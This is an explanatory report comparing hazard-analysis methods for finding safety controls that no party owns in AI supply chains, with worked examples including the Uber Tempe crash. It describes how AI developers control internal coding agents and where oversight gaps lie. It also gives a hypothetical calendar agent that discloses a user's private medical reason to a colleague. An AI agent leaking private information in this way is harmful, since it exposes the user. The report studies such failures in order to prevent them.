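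They would not otherwise have expected some of the hazards, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. But 50 hazards is far more than Leveson and Thomas recommend, and some items on the list are missing solutions rather than hazards. For example, one item is that the system lacks a central monitoring dashboard. Starting there could lead a team to build a dashboard without asking what harm it should prevent.

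Hong and colleagues designed a dashboard and then used STPA to check the design. They realised that nothing ensured an operator would look at the dashboard regularly or keep responding to its alerts. They proposed automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms, and a named person to check in with the operator every month. They found this control without a reliable owner before anyone had built the system, although they were reviewing their own proposal and knew it well.

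Hong and colleagues also examined what happens when the app's data scientists switch to a different version of the language model. One unsafe action was upgrading without a thorough analysis, perhaps because the data scientists trusted the new version's improvements and didn't check how it worked with the outside service. This is very close to the hospital's problem, except that the data scientists decide when to upgrade, so they know that a test is due. The study includes the suppliers of outside services as stakeholders with something to lose, but the action it examines in detail is one taken by the app's own team. It therefore did not test whether STPA would reveal a change that a supplier makes without telling anyone.

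*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts steps from STPA to write rules that software can enforce. It analyses a hypothetical AI agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and can list events, change them and send emails. When the user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, the agent moves a work meeting to make room for it, then emails a colleague and reveals the reason for the change.

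The researchers began with what the user and the other people at the meeting value, worked out the possible losses, and turned these into requirements. One requirement is that an email must not contain details that should be kept from its recipient. Another is that the agent must notify everyone invited to an event after changing it. Software outside the agent would check each use of a tool against the requirements and allow it, block it or ask the user to confirm.

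The researchers tested the idea with a formal model, a mathematical description that a program can search for violations. Without the rules, the program quickly found ways for private information to leak. When the rules were added, it found no leaks in the sequences of actions it examined, which were limited to a fixed length, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is stronger evidence than a list of plausible problems, but it applies to a simplified model, and the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules.

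The rules also depend on accurate labels that mark which information is private and what each tool can do. An organisation can probably trust the labels on its own tools. For tools from outside suppliers, Doshi and colleagues suggest using trusted vendors or having the labels certified before connecting the tools. They describe no control structure covering the suppliers, so the analysis doesn't settle who must recheck a label after a supplier changes its tool. Certifying a label once would leave the same gap as the hospital's single comparison before launch.

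## What do other hazard analysis methods add?

A hospital or software supplier that has never used STPA may well have used an older method such as FMEA, HAZOP or bow-tie diagrams. Analysts use FMEA to examine a system's parts, HAZOP for the flows between those parts, and bow-tie diagrams for the barriers against a particular accident. A company that applies one of these methods only to its own part of a system can easily miss a control that lies between it and another company. Among newer methods, STECA starts from documents, FRAM from everyday variation in people's work, and Net-HARMS from the effect of one task's failure on other tasks.

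### FMEA: how each part can fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of components or functions. For each one, analysts record how it could fail, why, what the effects would be, and which measures could prevent or limit them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that this focus on individual components distinguishes FMEA from methods that start from an accident. A variant called FMECA also ranks the failures, usually by severity and probability.

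Many teams score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. Suppose the developer and the hospital in the discharge-summary example separately score the same failure, a draft that omits a medication change. Each investigates only failures whose product is above 100, a threshold invented for this example.

| Who scores | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
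|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 3: a small fault in a general-purpose summary | 4: summaries often leave something out | 3: the integrator will test for it | 36 |
| Hospital | 9: a patient could be injured | 2: rare in the test before launch | 2: the integrator will test for it, and clinicians read every draft | 36 |
| Both together | 9 | 4 | 8: nobody tests for it, and clinicians easily miss omissions | 288 |

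Neither company investigates the failure, although a joint analysis would score it far above the limit. Both companies scored it low partly because they relied on a test that the integrator doesn't perform. An FMEA can help find unowned controls if the analysts record which party's check each detection score relies on, then ask that party whether it performs the check.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends FMEA to AI and includes causes outside the model, such as changes to the interfaces between programs, unclear routes for passing on a problem, and weak change control. Weak change control describes the hospital's problem well, but each company could examine its own procedures and find nothing wrong, because the developer tests every release and the hospital approves every change to its own software. As with STPA, the choice of boundary matters. If the hospital lists only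 the components it runs, it will leave out the developer's decision to release a model.

### HAZOP: how each flow can go wrong

Responsibility modelling takes its guidewords from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). *HAZOP failure* (Feltoe, 2013) describes a team going through an industrial process line by line, using guidewords to find departures from what the designers wanted to happen at each point. The common guidewords in *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies* are "no", "less", "more", "part of", "as well as", "reverse" and "other than". For a pipe carrying cooling water, "no" might lead the team to consider a closed valve, and "reverse" to consider water running back towards the pump.

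In the hospital example, the flows are data. The team could examine the point where the developer's model passes a draft to the integrator's tool. "Part of" suggests a draft with only some of the medication changes. "As well as" suggests one that includes another patient's details. "Other than" suggests a draft from a different model.

The last guideword helps only if the design intent specifies which model should be in use. If the intent is "a draft arrives in the correct format", the new model meets it and the team has no departure to discuss. If the intent is "a draft arrives from the version that the hospital tested", the replacement is a departure, and the team has to ask who would notice it.

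In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against using HAZOP to study AI developers, partly because it assumes well-defined points with a clear design intent. A connection between companies may have two intents, as when the developer intends to supply its best current model but the integrator intends to receive the same model as before. The two companies could find this disagreement by writing and signing a single statement of the connection's intent.

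That requires both companies to take part. Feltoe gives the leader of a HAZOP the main responsibility for its quality, but warns that weaknesses in the organisation can also spoil the result. In a study run by the hospital, an obvious weakness would be that none of the participants knows how often the developer changes the model.

### Bow-tie diagrams: barriers and their owners

A bow-tie diagram has one unwanted event in the middle, the threats that could cause it on the left, and its possible consequences on the right. Barriers on the left prevent the event, and barriers on the right limit the harm. *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (Johnson, Manton and colleagues, 2018) calls the event in the middle the "top event". It is close to what STPA calls a hazard, so the hospital would put the faulty summary there. The clinicians' review would be a barrier on the left, and a pharmacist's phone call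 to the patient two days later, if the hospital made such calls, would be a barrier on the right.

Johnson and colleagues require every barrier to be effective, independent of the other barriers, and auditable. They criticise a drilling contractor's diagram that had 20 barriers on the left and 32 on the right, because such a long list can give people a false sense of security. An active barrier also needs one element to detect the problem, one to decide what to do and one to act.

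This rule is useful in a supply chain because the three elements can belong to different companies. The developer knows when the model changes. The hospital can decide whether the new drafts are good enough. The integrator can act by returning to the old version, if the developer still offers it. These elements form a barrier only when the hospital learns of the change and the integrator learns of the hospital's decision.

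Analysts can also write an owner next to each barrier. The CAA's *Control ownership and type*, guidance from the UK's aviation regulator, recommends naming the post holder who makes sure a control is managed and has enough resources. It advises against simply naming the chief executive. Naming someone makes it easier to ask whether they have accepted the job and can do it.

Some controls may be left off the diagram and so never get an owner. Johnson and colleagues say that managing contractors and managing changes are not barriers in themselves, because they affect many barriers at once, and that they belong in the company's safety management system, which works alongside the diagram. That is reasonable for a refinery with one management system, but the hospital, the integrator and the developer each have their own, and the repeat comparison could be missing from all three. Johnson and colleagues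 allow exceptions for activities that are especially relevant to one barrier, so the hospital could add "notice of a new model" as a *degradation control*, a measure that keeps a barrier working, for the clinicians' review.

Barriers can also share a dependency that no one has noticed. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) warns that barriers that look independent on a diagram may share one vulnerable computer network. The clinicians' review and the pharmacist's call could rely on the same medication list. If the records system supplied an old list, both barriers would fail, and the owner of each might be relying on the other barrier to catch the error.

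In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) asked 35 IBM developers of AI agents to draw a bow-tie diagram for a risk that their team had tried to reduce. They used the diagrams mainly to study the teams' controls. Ownership problems came up in the interviews, where 15 of the 35 developers described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or fell outside what they saw as their own role. One team's agent relied on a tool with a security flaw, and the team that built it didn't consider the flaw a priority. The agent's developers couldn't fix the tool themselves, so they had to look for workarounds.

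All these teams worked for one company, so in principle a manager could have settled the matter. The study doesn't show how many unowned risks a bow-tie would reveal, because each developer chose a risk that someone had already worked on.

### STECA: reading a plan for missing parties

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) applies the ideas behind STPA to a *concept of operations*, a written description of how a system is supposed to work. Engineers usually write this description before a detailed design exists. An analyst can also apply STECA to contracts, manuals and published policies, which helps when a supplier won't take part in an analysis.

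Fleming and Leveson (2015), in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, begin with hazards and safety constraints, as in STPA. They then go through the text and ask of each passage who or what is acting, and whether it is a controller, a sensor, a device that carries out commands, or the process under control. They also record what it does in that role and why they classified it that way. From the answers they build control loops, join the loops into a control structure, and make three checks:

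1. Is somebody responsible for every safety constraint, and do any of their other goals conflict with it?
2. Does each controller have a suitable goal, a way to act, and feedback about the result?
3. Could two controllers give conflicting commands, or have different information about the same process?

Fleming and Leveson tried this on an American plan for aircraft to follow computer-calculated routes that specify where each aircraft should be and when. The plan made air traffic controllers responsible both for keeping aircraft apart and for keeping each one on its route. An instruction that returned one aircraft to its route could therefore send it towards another aircraft. They proposed an explicit rule that keeping aircraft apart comes first. They also noticed that an aircraft could receive approved routes from both air traffic control and its airline. One solution was for the airline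 to stop negotiating routes once a flight was active.

An earlier hazard analysis of the same plan listed "Human error" as a cause, which is little help to a designer. Using STECA, Fleming and Leveson found more specific problems and remedies, but they compared their own method with selected parts of the older analysis.

The first reading question would be useful in the hospital example. Suppose the integrator's manual contains the sentence "Performance is reviewed after significant updates," which might reassure a hospital manager. The analyst asks who reviews performance and finds no answer, and can then ask who decides that an update is significant and how that person learns about the update.

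*A Systems‐Based Approach for Analyzing Interorganizational Coordination Within Port Risk Control Structures* describes a related method designed for several organisations. The researchers tested it on the public information guide of the port of Halifax, Canada, to see how the guide's coordination arrangements contribute to accountability, predictability and common understanding. The test was only a proof of concept, but it suggests that a published guide can be a starting point for finding gaps between organisations.

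### Missing names in AI developers' frameworks

Carlucci and colleagues used STECA to study how frontier AI developers say they control the coding agents they use internally. They combined public material from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with the requirements of Californian and EU law, and wrote a concept of operations for a generic developer. From this they built a model with 21 rows, each listing a controller, its action, what it acts on, and its feedback. They used the model to raise about 50 points about completeness and consistency. The sources were fairly detailed about enforcing rules and monitoring agents, but much less so about who maintains the rules and how the parties coordinate.

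Four actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive internal resources a model may use
- assessing catastrophic risks from internal use and preparing the quarterly summaries required in California
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model's use if confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, within 15 days or, for imminent threats, 24 hours

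California law already requires the company to assess these risks and report incidents. The documents don't show who inside the company does this work, so an outsider can't check whether that person has the authority, information and means to do it.

The documents also name four mechanisms that enforce rules: access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated code tests, and *sandboxes*, which are restricted environments for running an agent. The documents do not name who writes the rules. Someone may review each change to the code, but Carlucci and colleagues found no party that reviews how the rules shift over time. Small exceptions could each look reasonable but together leave the rules much weaker.

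In the third pattern, a senior safety officer can expand a model's use by allowing temporary deployment before a full audit, but Carlucci and colleagues found no named counterpart with authority to reduce it. This finding is less convincing than the other two. Their own model also gives the safety officer decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment, and the missing power to pause a model is already on the list of four actions. Still, it is sensible to ask whether the person who can approve an early deployment is also responsible for stopping it later.

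Carlucci and colleagues caution that the companies may have owners they haven't disclosed. The generic developer is also a composite, so a gap in the model may not exist at any particular company, and one company's document could hide a gap in another's. Because the model covers only the developer, it can't show whether the developer and its customers have divided their duties properly.

A missing name is therefore a reason to ask the company who is responsible, not proof of an unowned control gap. The hospital could use STECA in the same way by reading the developer's terms, the integrator's manual and its own policy together, listing every action not assigned to a named party, and sending the list to its suppliers.

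### FRAM: when ordinary variations combine

Naming every owner doesn't guarantee that their work fits together. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, is a way to study how people's normal adjustments can combine into a hazard. *Implementing structured follow-up of neonatal and paediatric patients* explains that analysts model how work usually succeeds in practice ("work-as-done") and compare this with the official procedure ("work-as-imagined").

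The analysts divide the work into *functions*, which are the activities needed to produce a result, and describe up to six aspects of each one. For drafting a discharge summary, these could be:

| Aspect | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or is transformed by it | A clinician's request for a draft |
| Output | The result | The draft |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The medication list is up to date |
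| Resource | What it uses | Ward notes, the medication list and the model |
| Control | What regulates it | The integrator's instructions to the model |
| Time | Limits on when it happens | Before the patient leaves |

The analysts link two functions when the output of one supplies an aspect of the other. Here, the precondition depends on a pharmacist updating the medication list. The analysts then consider how each function normally varies and what happens when several vary at once.

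Suppose pharmacists usually finish the list by noon but sometimes take until three. Clinicians usually request drafts in the afternoon, but in the morning when the ward needs beds. They usually compare the draft with the list, but on busy days some read only the draft. The hospital tolerates each variation. On a very busy day all three happen together, and a patient goes home with a summary based on yesterday's list.

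Nobody has done anything unusual. The missing control is a rule or software check that makes the draft wait for the updated list, and neither the pharmacists, the clinicians nor the integrator has agreed to provide it. An FMEA might miss this because no part has failed. FRAM could reveal it if the analysts know how work on busy days differs from the written procedure.

Researchers have used FRAM to study hospital discharge. In *Hospital discharge of the elderly*, the people who did the work defined the functions. *Exploring interdependencies, vulnerabilities, gaps and bridges in care transitions* treats discharge as a set of daily activities within and between organisations, so the model can extend beyond the hospital to the family doctor.

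Carlucci and colleagues also used FRAM on their generic AI developer. They found one pattern that is almost the same as the hospital's problem, in which a new model changes an agent's behaviour overnight while the checks remain calibrated to the old model. In a second, slower pattern, permission exceptions accumulate and reviewers' workloads grow, so several safeguards weaken together because people are responding to the same pressure to work faster.

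They inferred these patterns from public documents, although FRAM is designed for observing real work. They did not confirm that either pattern occurs in practice. Because an AI agent may act differently on similar tasks, they also had to change FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little. The hospital's analysts would need to make the same change for the drafting tool.

A FRAM diagram can also hide a missing owner. In the developer study, a single function covers setting and maintaining policies, and the safety team, company leaders, and the platform and security staff are all listed as performing it. The STECA analysis had found that the public documents didn't identify who wrote several of those policies. Analysts using FRAM to find unowned gaps should therefore ask which party performs each part of a shared function.

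### Net-HARMS: when one task's failure reaches another

In FRAM, a hazard can arise even when every task stays within its normal range. The Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System (Net-HARMS) is better suited to tracing the effects of a task that has gone wrong. Dallat, Salmon and Goode designed it to help practitioners find risks across a whole work system, including *emergent risks*, which arise when risks in different parts of the system interact.

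Analysts break the work into tasks and draw a network showing which tasks affect one another. They check each task against a list of ways it could go wrong, such as someone leaving it out, doing it late or passing on the wrong information. They then trace how each problem would affect the connected tasks. In a first comparison with accident data, the method identified almost all the risks that featured in the accidents.

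In the hospital example, the analysts could start with the developer failing to give notice of a new model. One linked task is the integrator's investigation of errors that clinicians report. The integrator's engineers don't know the model has changed, so they look for a fault in their own software, find none and close the report as an isolated mistake. The hospital hears that the tool is working normally, so it sees no reason to review drafts more carefully.

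This reveals another control that no party owns, namely checking whether the model has changed before closing an error report. The integrator must investigate, but its procedure doesn't include this check, and the developer hasn't supplied the information needed for it. Analysts who looked at the notice and the investigation separately might record "no notice" and "slow investigation" without seeing that the missing notice could make the investigation falsely reassuring.

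The disadvantage is the number of links to examine. The hospital's STPA diagram ended with nine control actions. If the analysts treated each action as a task that could affect the other eight, they would have 72 links to examine, with several possible problems for each. They can leave out links that make no sense, but they need people from different companies to judge which to leave out. They also can't trace links to or from a task that is missing from the network.

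### Choosing a method

The best method depends partly on what information the analysts can get. A hospital with only its suppliers' documents could begin with STECA, while one that can observe its wards and talk to its suppliers could use FRAM or Net-HARMS. Carlucci and colleagues suggest using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, although they ran the three in parallel and haven't tested that order.

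| Method | What the analysts start with | Question they ask | Unowned gap they could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A list of components and functions | How could each one fail, and what would follow? | A check that each company expects another to perform, and counts on when it scores a failure |
| HAZOP | A description of each flow and its purpose | How could the flow depart from its purpose? | A connection whose purpose two companies understand differently, so neither checks it |
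| Bow-tie | One unwanted event, with its threats and consequences | What prevents the event or limits the harm, and who owns each barrier? | A barrier with no owner, or one divided between companies that don't exchange the necessary information |
| STECA | Plans, policies, manuals and contracts | Who performs each action, with what feedback, and how do the parties coordinate? | A duty that a document describes without naming who holds it |
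| FRAM | Observations of everyday work | Could normal variations combine into a hazard? | Coordination that nobody manages because each activity looks acceptable |
| Net-HARMS | A network of linked tasks | What would one task's failure do to the others? | A check needed when another party's task fails, which nobody has agreed to perform |

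## What did the methods find in the Uber crash in Tempe, and would they have found it earlier?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Researchers have analysed the crash with at least nine methods, so we can compare the methods on a real accident involving AI. The analyses agree that several safeguards were missing or switched off. But every analyst already knew about the crash, so their results are weak evidence that the methods would have found these gaps in advance.

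### The last six seconds

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo XC90. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account of the crash is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

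At 9:58 pm, after driving itself for about 19 minutes, the car approached Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards a phone that is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
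| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Has not yet taken over |
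| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The delay was meant to give the safety driver time to take over, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

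### Which controls had an owner?

Uber developed, integrated and deployed the driving system, and Volvo supplied the car. Two public authorities could have set conditions for the tests. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for vehicles, while Arizona regulates their use on its roads.

The last column below applies the four conditions of ownership to the NTSB's findings, because the NTSB does not assign blame or ask who owned each control.

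| Control | What was wrong | Owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road and taking over | The safety driver was looking at a phone | The safety driver, who failed |
| Volvo's automatic braking, or an equivalent | Uber switched it off and replaced only part of it | None for the missing part |
| Checking that safety drivers pay attention | Managers rarely looked at the camera recordings | Uber's managers, who failed |
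| Assessing the risks of the tests | The person in charge had no experience in safety management | None with the means |
| Outside review of the test plan | Neither authority required one | None |

The safety driver had accepted the duty, could take control at any time and had a clear view. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It also concludes from decades of research that people are very bad at watching an automated system for rare failures. The driver therefore owned this safety control, but Uber had made it depend on a task that people do badly, and had removed the second person from the car in autumn 2017.

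Volvo's car could warn its driver and brake automatically for pedestrians. Volvo had enabled Uber to design the test car so that these functions switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered Volvo's and Uber's systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming ideal sensors. Automatic braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph before impact in the other three.

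After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on rules for which system has priority. The two systems now run together, so the companies probably could have kept this control. But the NTSB doesn't describe anyone at either company whose job was to replace everything they had switched off.

Checking the safety drivers' attention did have an owner. Uber's managers had the authority to do it and recordings from a camera facing the driver in each car, but they failed to carry it out. Uber had a rule against using phones and told investigators that managers checked the recordings at random. It could not document how often, and said that checks usually followed a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. Staffing may have made the checks harder, with 16 supervisors for 254 safety drivers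 in Tempe.

A RACI chart might have listed an owner for risk assessment, because Uber had made its head of operations the safety manager. The NTSB found that this person lacked experience in safety management, and that Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan. Uber described the move to one safety driver as an operational decision, and the person expected to assess whether the change was safe was also in charge of operations.

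Outside review is the clearest example of a missing control that no party owned. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. Arizona did not require an application for tests with a person in the car. NHTSA usually oversees vehicles and the states oversee drivers, but this division fits poorly when software drives under human supervision. Arizona had the authority to act, since its governor had Uber's testing suspended eight days after the crash.

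### Eight methods on the same crash

In 2019, *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, applied eight methods to the crash to help choose one for a possible national body to investigate road collisions in Britain. The study recommended two linked diagrams, the Actor Map and the AcciMap.

An *Actor Map* lists, by level, everyone and everything that could have influenced an accident. The map for Tempe has eight levels, from international bodies at the top, through governments, regulators and companies, down to equipment and surroundings. It includes 19 actors, among them Volvo, California's regulators and the road's central reservation.

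An *AcciMap* uses the same levels to show what each actor did or failed to do, with arrows showing how these influenced one another. The Tempe AcciMap contains 39 decisions, actions and events. One path leads from Arizona's hopes of economic growth to its governor encouraging Uber to test there. Another leads from Uber's decision to disable Volvo's safety system to the lack of automatic braking in the crash.

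The comparison used four groups of criteria:

- how many of six levels of a system a method covers, from equipment to government
- how many of seven principles of accident causation it can represent, such as multiple causes and poor feedback between levels
- seven methodological criteria, including reliability, validity and complexity
- six practical criteria, including ease of use and training time

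Three human-factors experts made the comparison, according to Stanton's (2019) guide for policymakers, which has the same main title. The guide gives many of their ratings, and the table shows a selection.

| Method | What it shows | Levels (of 6) | Principles (of 7) | Evidence of validity | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Decisions and events at each level | 6 | 6 | Medium | High |
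| CAST | Failures of control at each level | 6 | 5 | Not rated | Low |
| EAST | Networks of tasks, people and information | 5 | 5 | Not rated | Medium |
| Fault tree | Combinations of causes below one event | 4 | 5 | High | Medium |
| HFACS | Failures sorted into fixed categories | 4 | 5 | Medium | High |
| STEP | A timeline for each actor | 4 | 5 | Not rated | High |
| FRAM | Variation in linked activities | 4 | 3 | Not rated | Low |
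| Bow-tie | Barriers before and after one event | 3 | 4 | Not rated | Medium |

AcciMap came out best overall. It was quick to apply, needed little training and covered every level. But one group of criteria favours it, because that group is based on the seven principles of the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who also devised AcciMap. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that its high score there is perhaps unsurprising. The experts also did the analyses themselves and then relied on their own judgement to assess the methods. In their favour, they did not recommend EAST, which Stanton helped to create.

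The principle that a system can drift from safe to unsafe over time is especially relevant to Tempe, but AcciMap cannot represent it. Uber switched off Volvo's braking, limited its own and removed the second person. It made these decisions separately, each for a plausible reason, and each weakened its safeguards. An AcciMap can include such decisions, but it does not show how each one reduced the margin of safety.

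None of the criteria covers whether a method identifies who should own a missing control. The AcciMap led to 21 possible recommendations, including permits for road tests and two people in each car. It assigns them to levels of the system, but not always to a named party. For example, "Develop new standards for vehicle automation" appears under both international and national bodies, so each could leave the work to the other. The NTSB addressed each of its six recommendations to a named organisation.

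### What CAST showed

CAST (Causal Analysis using Systems Theory) is the form of STAMP used to investigate accidents. Analysts draw the control structure at the time of the accident, then identify which safety constraints nobody enforced at each level. They sort the failures into inadequate constraints, poorly executed control actions, and missing or inadequate feedback.

CAST identified failures at every level in the Tempe crash. Governments had no rules for assessing the risks of automated-vehicle tests. The brick path the city had built across the central reservation looked like a crossing, and there were only small signs against using it. Uber's training did not prevent safety drivers from using phones, and nothing stopped Uber's engineers from disabling Volvo's system.

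CAST also identified Volvo's part in the decision, because Volvo had allowed Uber to disable the system. The Actor Map includes Volvo, but the AcciMap shows only Uber's decision. CAST's result is more useful for finding unowned controls because it leads to the question of what Volvo should have required before agreeing.

The FRAM analysis was narrower. Its 13 activities, seven of which had gone wrong, concerned only the pedestrian, the car and the safety driver. No activity represented Uber's managers or the authorities, so the diagram could not show that nobody reviewed the test plan. This result partly reflects what the analysts chose to include, since FRAM can cover such activities, as it did in the study of AI developers.

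### What the final accident report changed

Stanton and colleagues worked from a short preliminary report and news stories, because the NTSB had not finished its investigation. Comparing their analyses with the final report gives a rough test of what the methods can do with incomplete information.

Some of the early information was wrong. The analyses describe an unlit road, and one of their recommendations is to improve the lighting, but the NTSB found that street lights would have lit Herzberg's path well enough for the safety driver to see her. The analyses also say Volvo's braking was disabled because of fears of an erratic ride, without mentioning the radar and brake conflicts. Engineers had to solve those conflicts before the remedy, "leave safety systems intact," was possible.

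A third difference concerns ownership directly. SAE International, an engineering standards body, published guidelines in March 2015 that covered the training and oversight of safety drivers. According to the AcciMap and CAST analyses, SAE had no technical standard for testing automated vehicles on roads. This is partly right, because the guidelines contained no performance criteria or test procedures. For the supervision of safety drivers, though, the gap was that no authority required Uber to follow the guidelines.

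The eight analyses also missed two of the NTSB's most important findings about Uber, that managers rarely checked the recordings and that the head of operations was also the safety manager. They did note that the car did not monitor the driver's alertness and that Uber had not planned for risky behaviour. The CAST analysis concluded that the failures mainly concerned control rather than feedback. The analysts might have changed that conclusion if they had seen the final report, since rarely checking recordings is a failure of feedback.

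A method can prompt analysts to ask whether anyone checks the safety drivers, but the analysts need somebody who can answer. Stanton and colleagues had no access to Uber's staff. An outside analyst before the crash would have had even less information, because there was no preliminary report yet.

### Duties, liability and pressure

Ryan and colleagues had the final report when they drew their responsibility models of the crash. One diagram shows the duties before the accident, and the other adds guidewords for how each duty went wrong, such as "insufficient" for Uber's risk analysis and "late" for the collision warning. The links between the duties show that other people's failures made the safety driver's job harder, because poor risk assessment affected the driving system, which then warned the driver too late.

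Their table lists eight findings, seven of which they judge contributed to the crash. Four of those concern Uber: limited monitoring of drivers, poor risk analysis, disabled automatic braking and a weak safety culture. The table lists no legal duty on Uber for any of the four. It lists established good practice as a standard for three of them but no standard for monitoring drivers, although SAE's guidelines covered driver oversight.

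The safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, is the only party in the table whose legal liability was established. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court without admitting liability, so no court tested its civil responsibility. An organisation that looked only at legal liability would have learned very little from the crash about unowned controls.

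The models treat Uber as a single actor because public documents do not name the individuals involved. But the NTSB report identifies the role of head of operations. Adding that role to the diagram and applying the guideword "misassigned" would have revealed a named owner who lacked the necessary expertise.

Carl Macrae's organisational analysis, as Ryan and colleagues summarise it, helps explain why people at Uber might not have acted on what they knew. Staff were under pressure to deliver a working system, partly because they feared for the organisation's survival. They had so much data from the cars that they fell behind in learning from it. The organisation put smooth normal driving ahead of safety, relied too heavily on safety drivers staying alert for long periods, and discouraged or disempowered staff who had safety concerns. Even a complete responsibility chart could have failed to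 show that the risk owners it listed felt unable to speak up.

### Would anyone have found the gaps beforehand?

Analysts who know the outcome know which facts matter, and Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that this hindsight problem applies to their own analysis of Tempe. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the events were predictable "except for the exact time and place", but he was writing after the crash, when that was easier to say.

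Some of the information available before the crash was reassuring. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of these, and no test car hit a pedestrian in any of them. The stretch of road where the crash happened had no recorded pedestrian injuries or deaths in ten years. The safety driver had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, had no disciplinary record, and had received a reward for good performance a few months earlier.

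The table lists other signs of danger that existed before 18 March 2018. For each one, it gives a step in one of the methods that would have led someone to ask about it, and who had the standing to ask.

| Fact before the crash | Step that would have asked for it | Who could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Safety drivers often met people crossing away from crosswalks, but the software made no allowance for them | STPA, step 4: what could give the system a wrong picture of the road? | Uber |
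| Volvo's braking was off, and Uber's system would not brake hard to soften a crash | Bow-tie: which barriers remain, and do they all depend on the safety driver? | Uber; Volvo before agreeing |
| Uber had caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule, and checks were rare | STPA, step 2: what feedback do supervisors get about attention? | Uber |
| One person now did the work of two | Responsibility modelling: "overloaded" and "changes" | Uber |
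| The head of operations was also the safety manager | Responsibility modelling: "misassigned" | Uber |
| Arizona required no safety plan for these tests | STECA: who reviews the plan? | Anyone who read the rules |

Arizona and NHTSA could also have required companies to answer questions about the first five facts before testing. Arizona could have required a permit, as California did.

The case that the methods would have found the problems before the crash is strongest for the first two rows. A car hitting a pedestrian was a foreseeable hazard, and Uber trained its safety drivers with motorised dummies that stood in for people crossing the road. A team that included software engineers and safety drivers, and that started from this hazard, would probably have noticed that the training covered a danger the software did not. They might not have discovered that each time the software reclassified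 Herzberg, it erased the record of her path. Someone would have had to ask what happens to the tracking record when the classification changes, or examine recordings in which it kept changing.

The phone violations are harder to interpret. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber retrained nine of the 18 safety drivers with phone violations and dismissed the other nine. It had evidence of a problem but treated it as individual misconduct. An analyst could have pointed out that managers mostly checked for phone use after a report, so the true number of violations was probably higher. In 2017 the NTSB had also recommended that six car makers develop better ways to detect inattentive drivers in the partially automated cars they sold. Uber was not among the six, but the risk was similar.

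Uber's managers might therefore have learned little about phones from a hazard analysis, but it could still have made them decide who would monitor drivers' attention and how often. It is uncertain whether they would have acted, given the pressures Macrae describes. Uber restored the second person and introduced live monitoring of drivers' attention within nine months of the crash, but by then it had to account for a death and had lost its permission to test in Arizona.

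The other difficulty is access. Uber could have answered every question in the table, while outsiders could have answered only the last one from public documents. Volvo knew its own braking was switched off, and could have asked what would replace it before enabling Uber's design. Safety drivers knew about the pedestrians, but it was only after the crash that Uber introduced a system for any employee to request a halt to testing over safety concerns.

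Pennsylvania's experience suggests that an authority with the standing to ask can get answers. In July 2018 its transportation department published voluntary guidance under which companies describe their safety measures, including how they will deal with inattentive safety drivers. By the time of the NTSB's report six companies had applied, and the department asked all six for more documents or clarification before granting a permit. Officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance, so Pennsylvania's example doesn't prove that they would have asked the right questions before the crash.

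## Could the gaps behind other AI incidents have been found beforehand?

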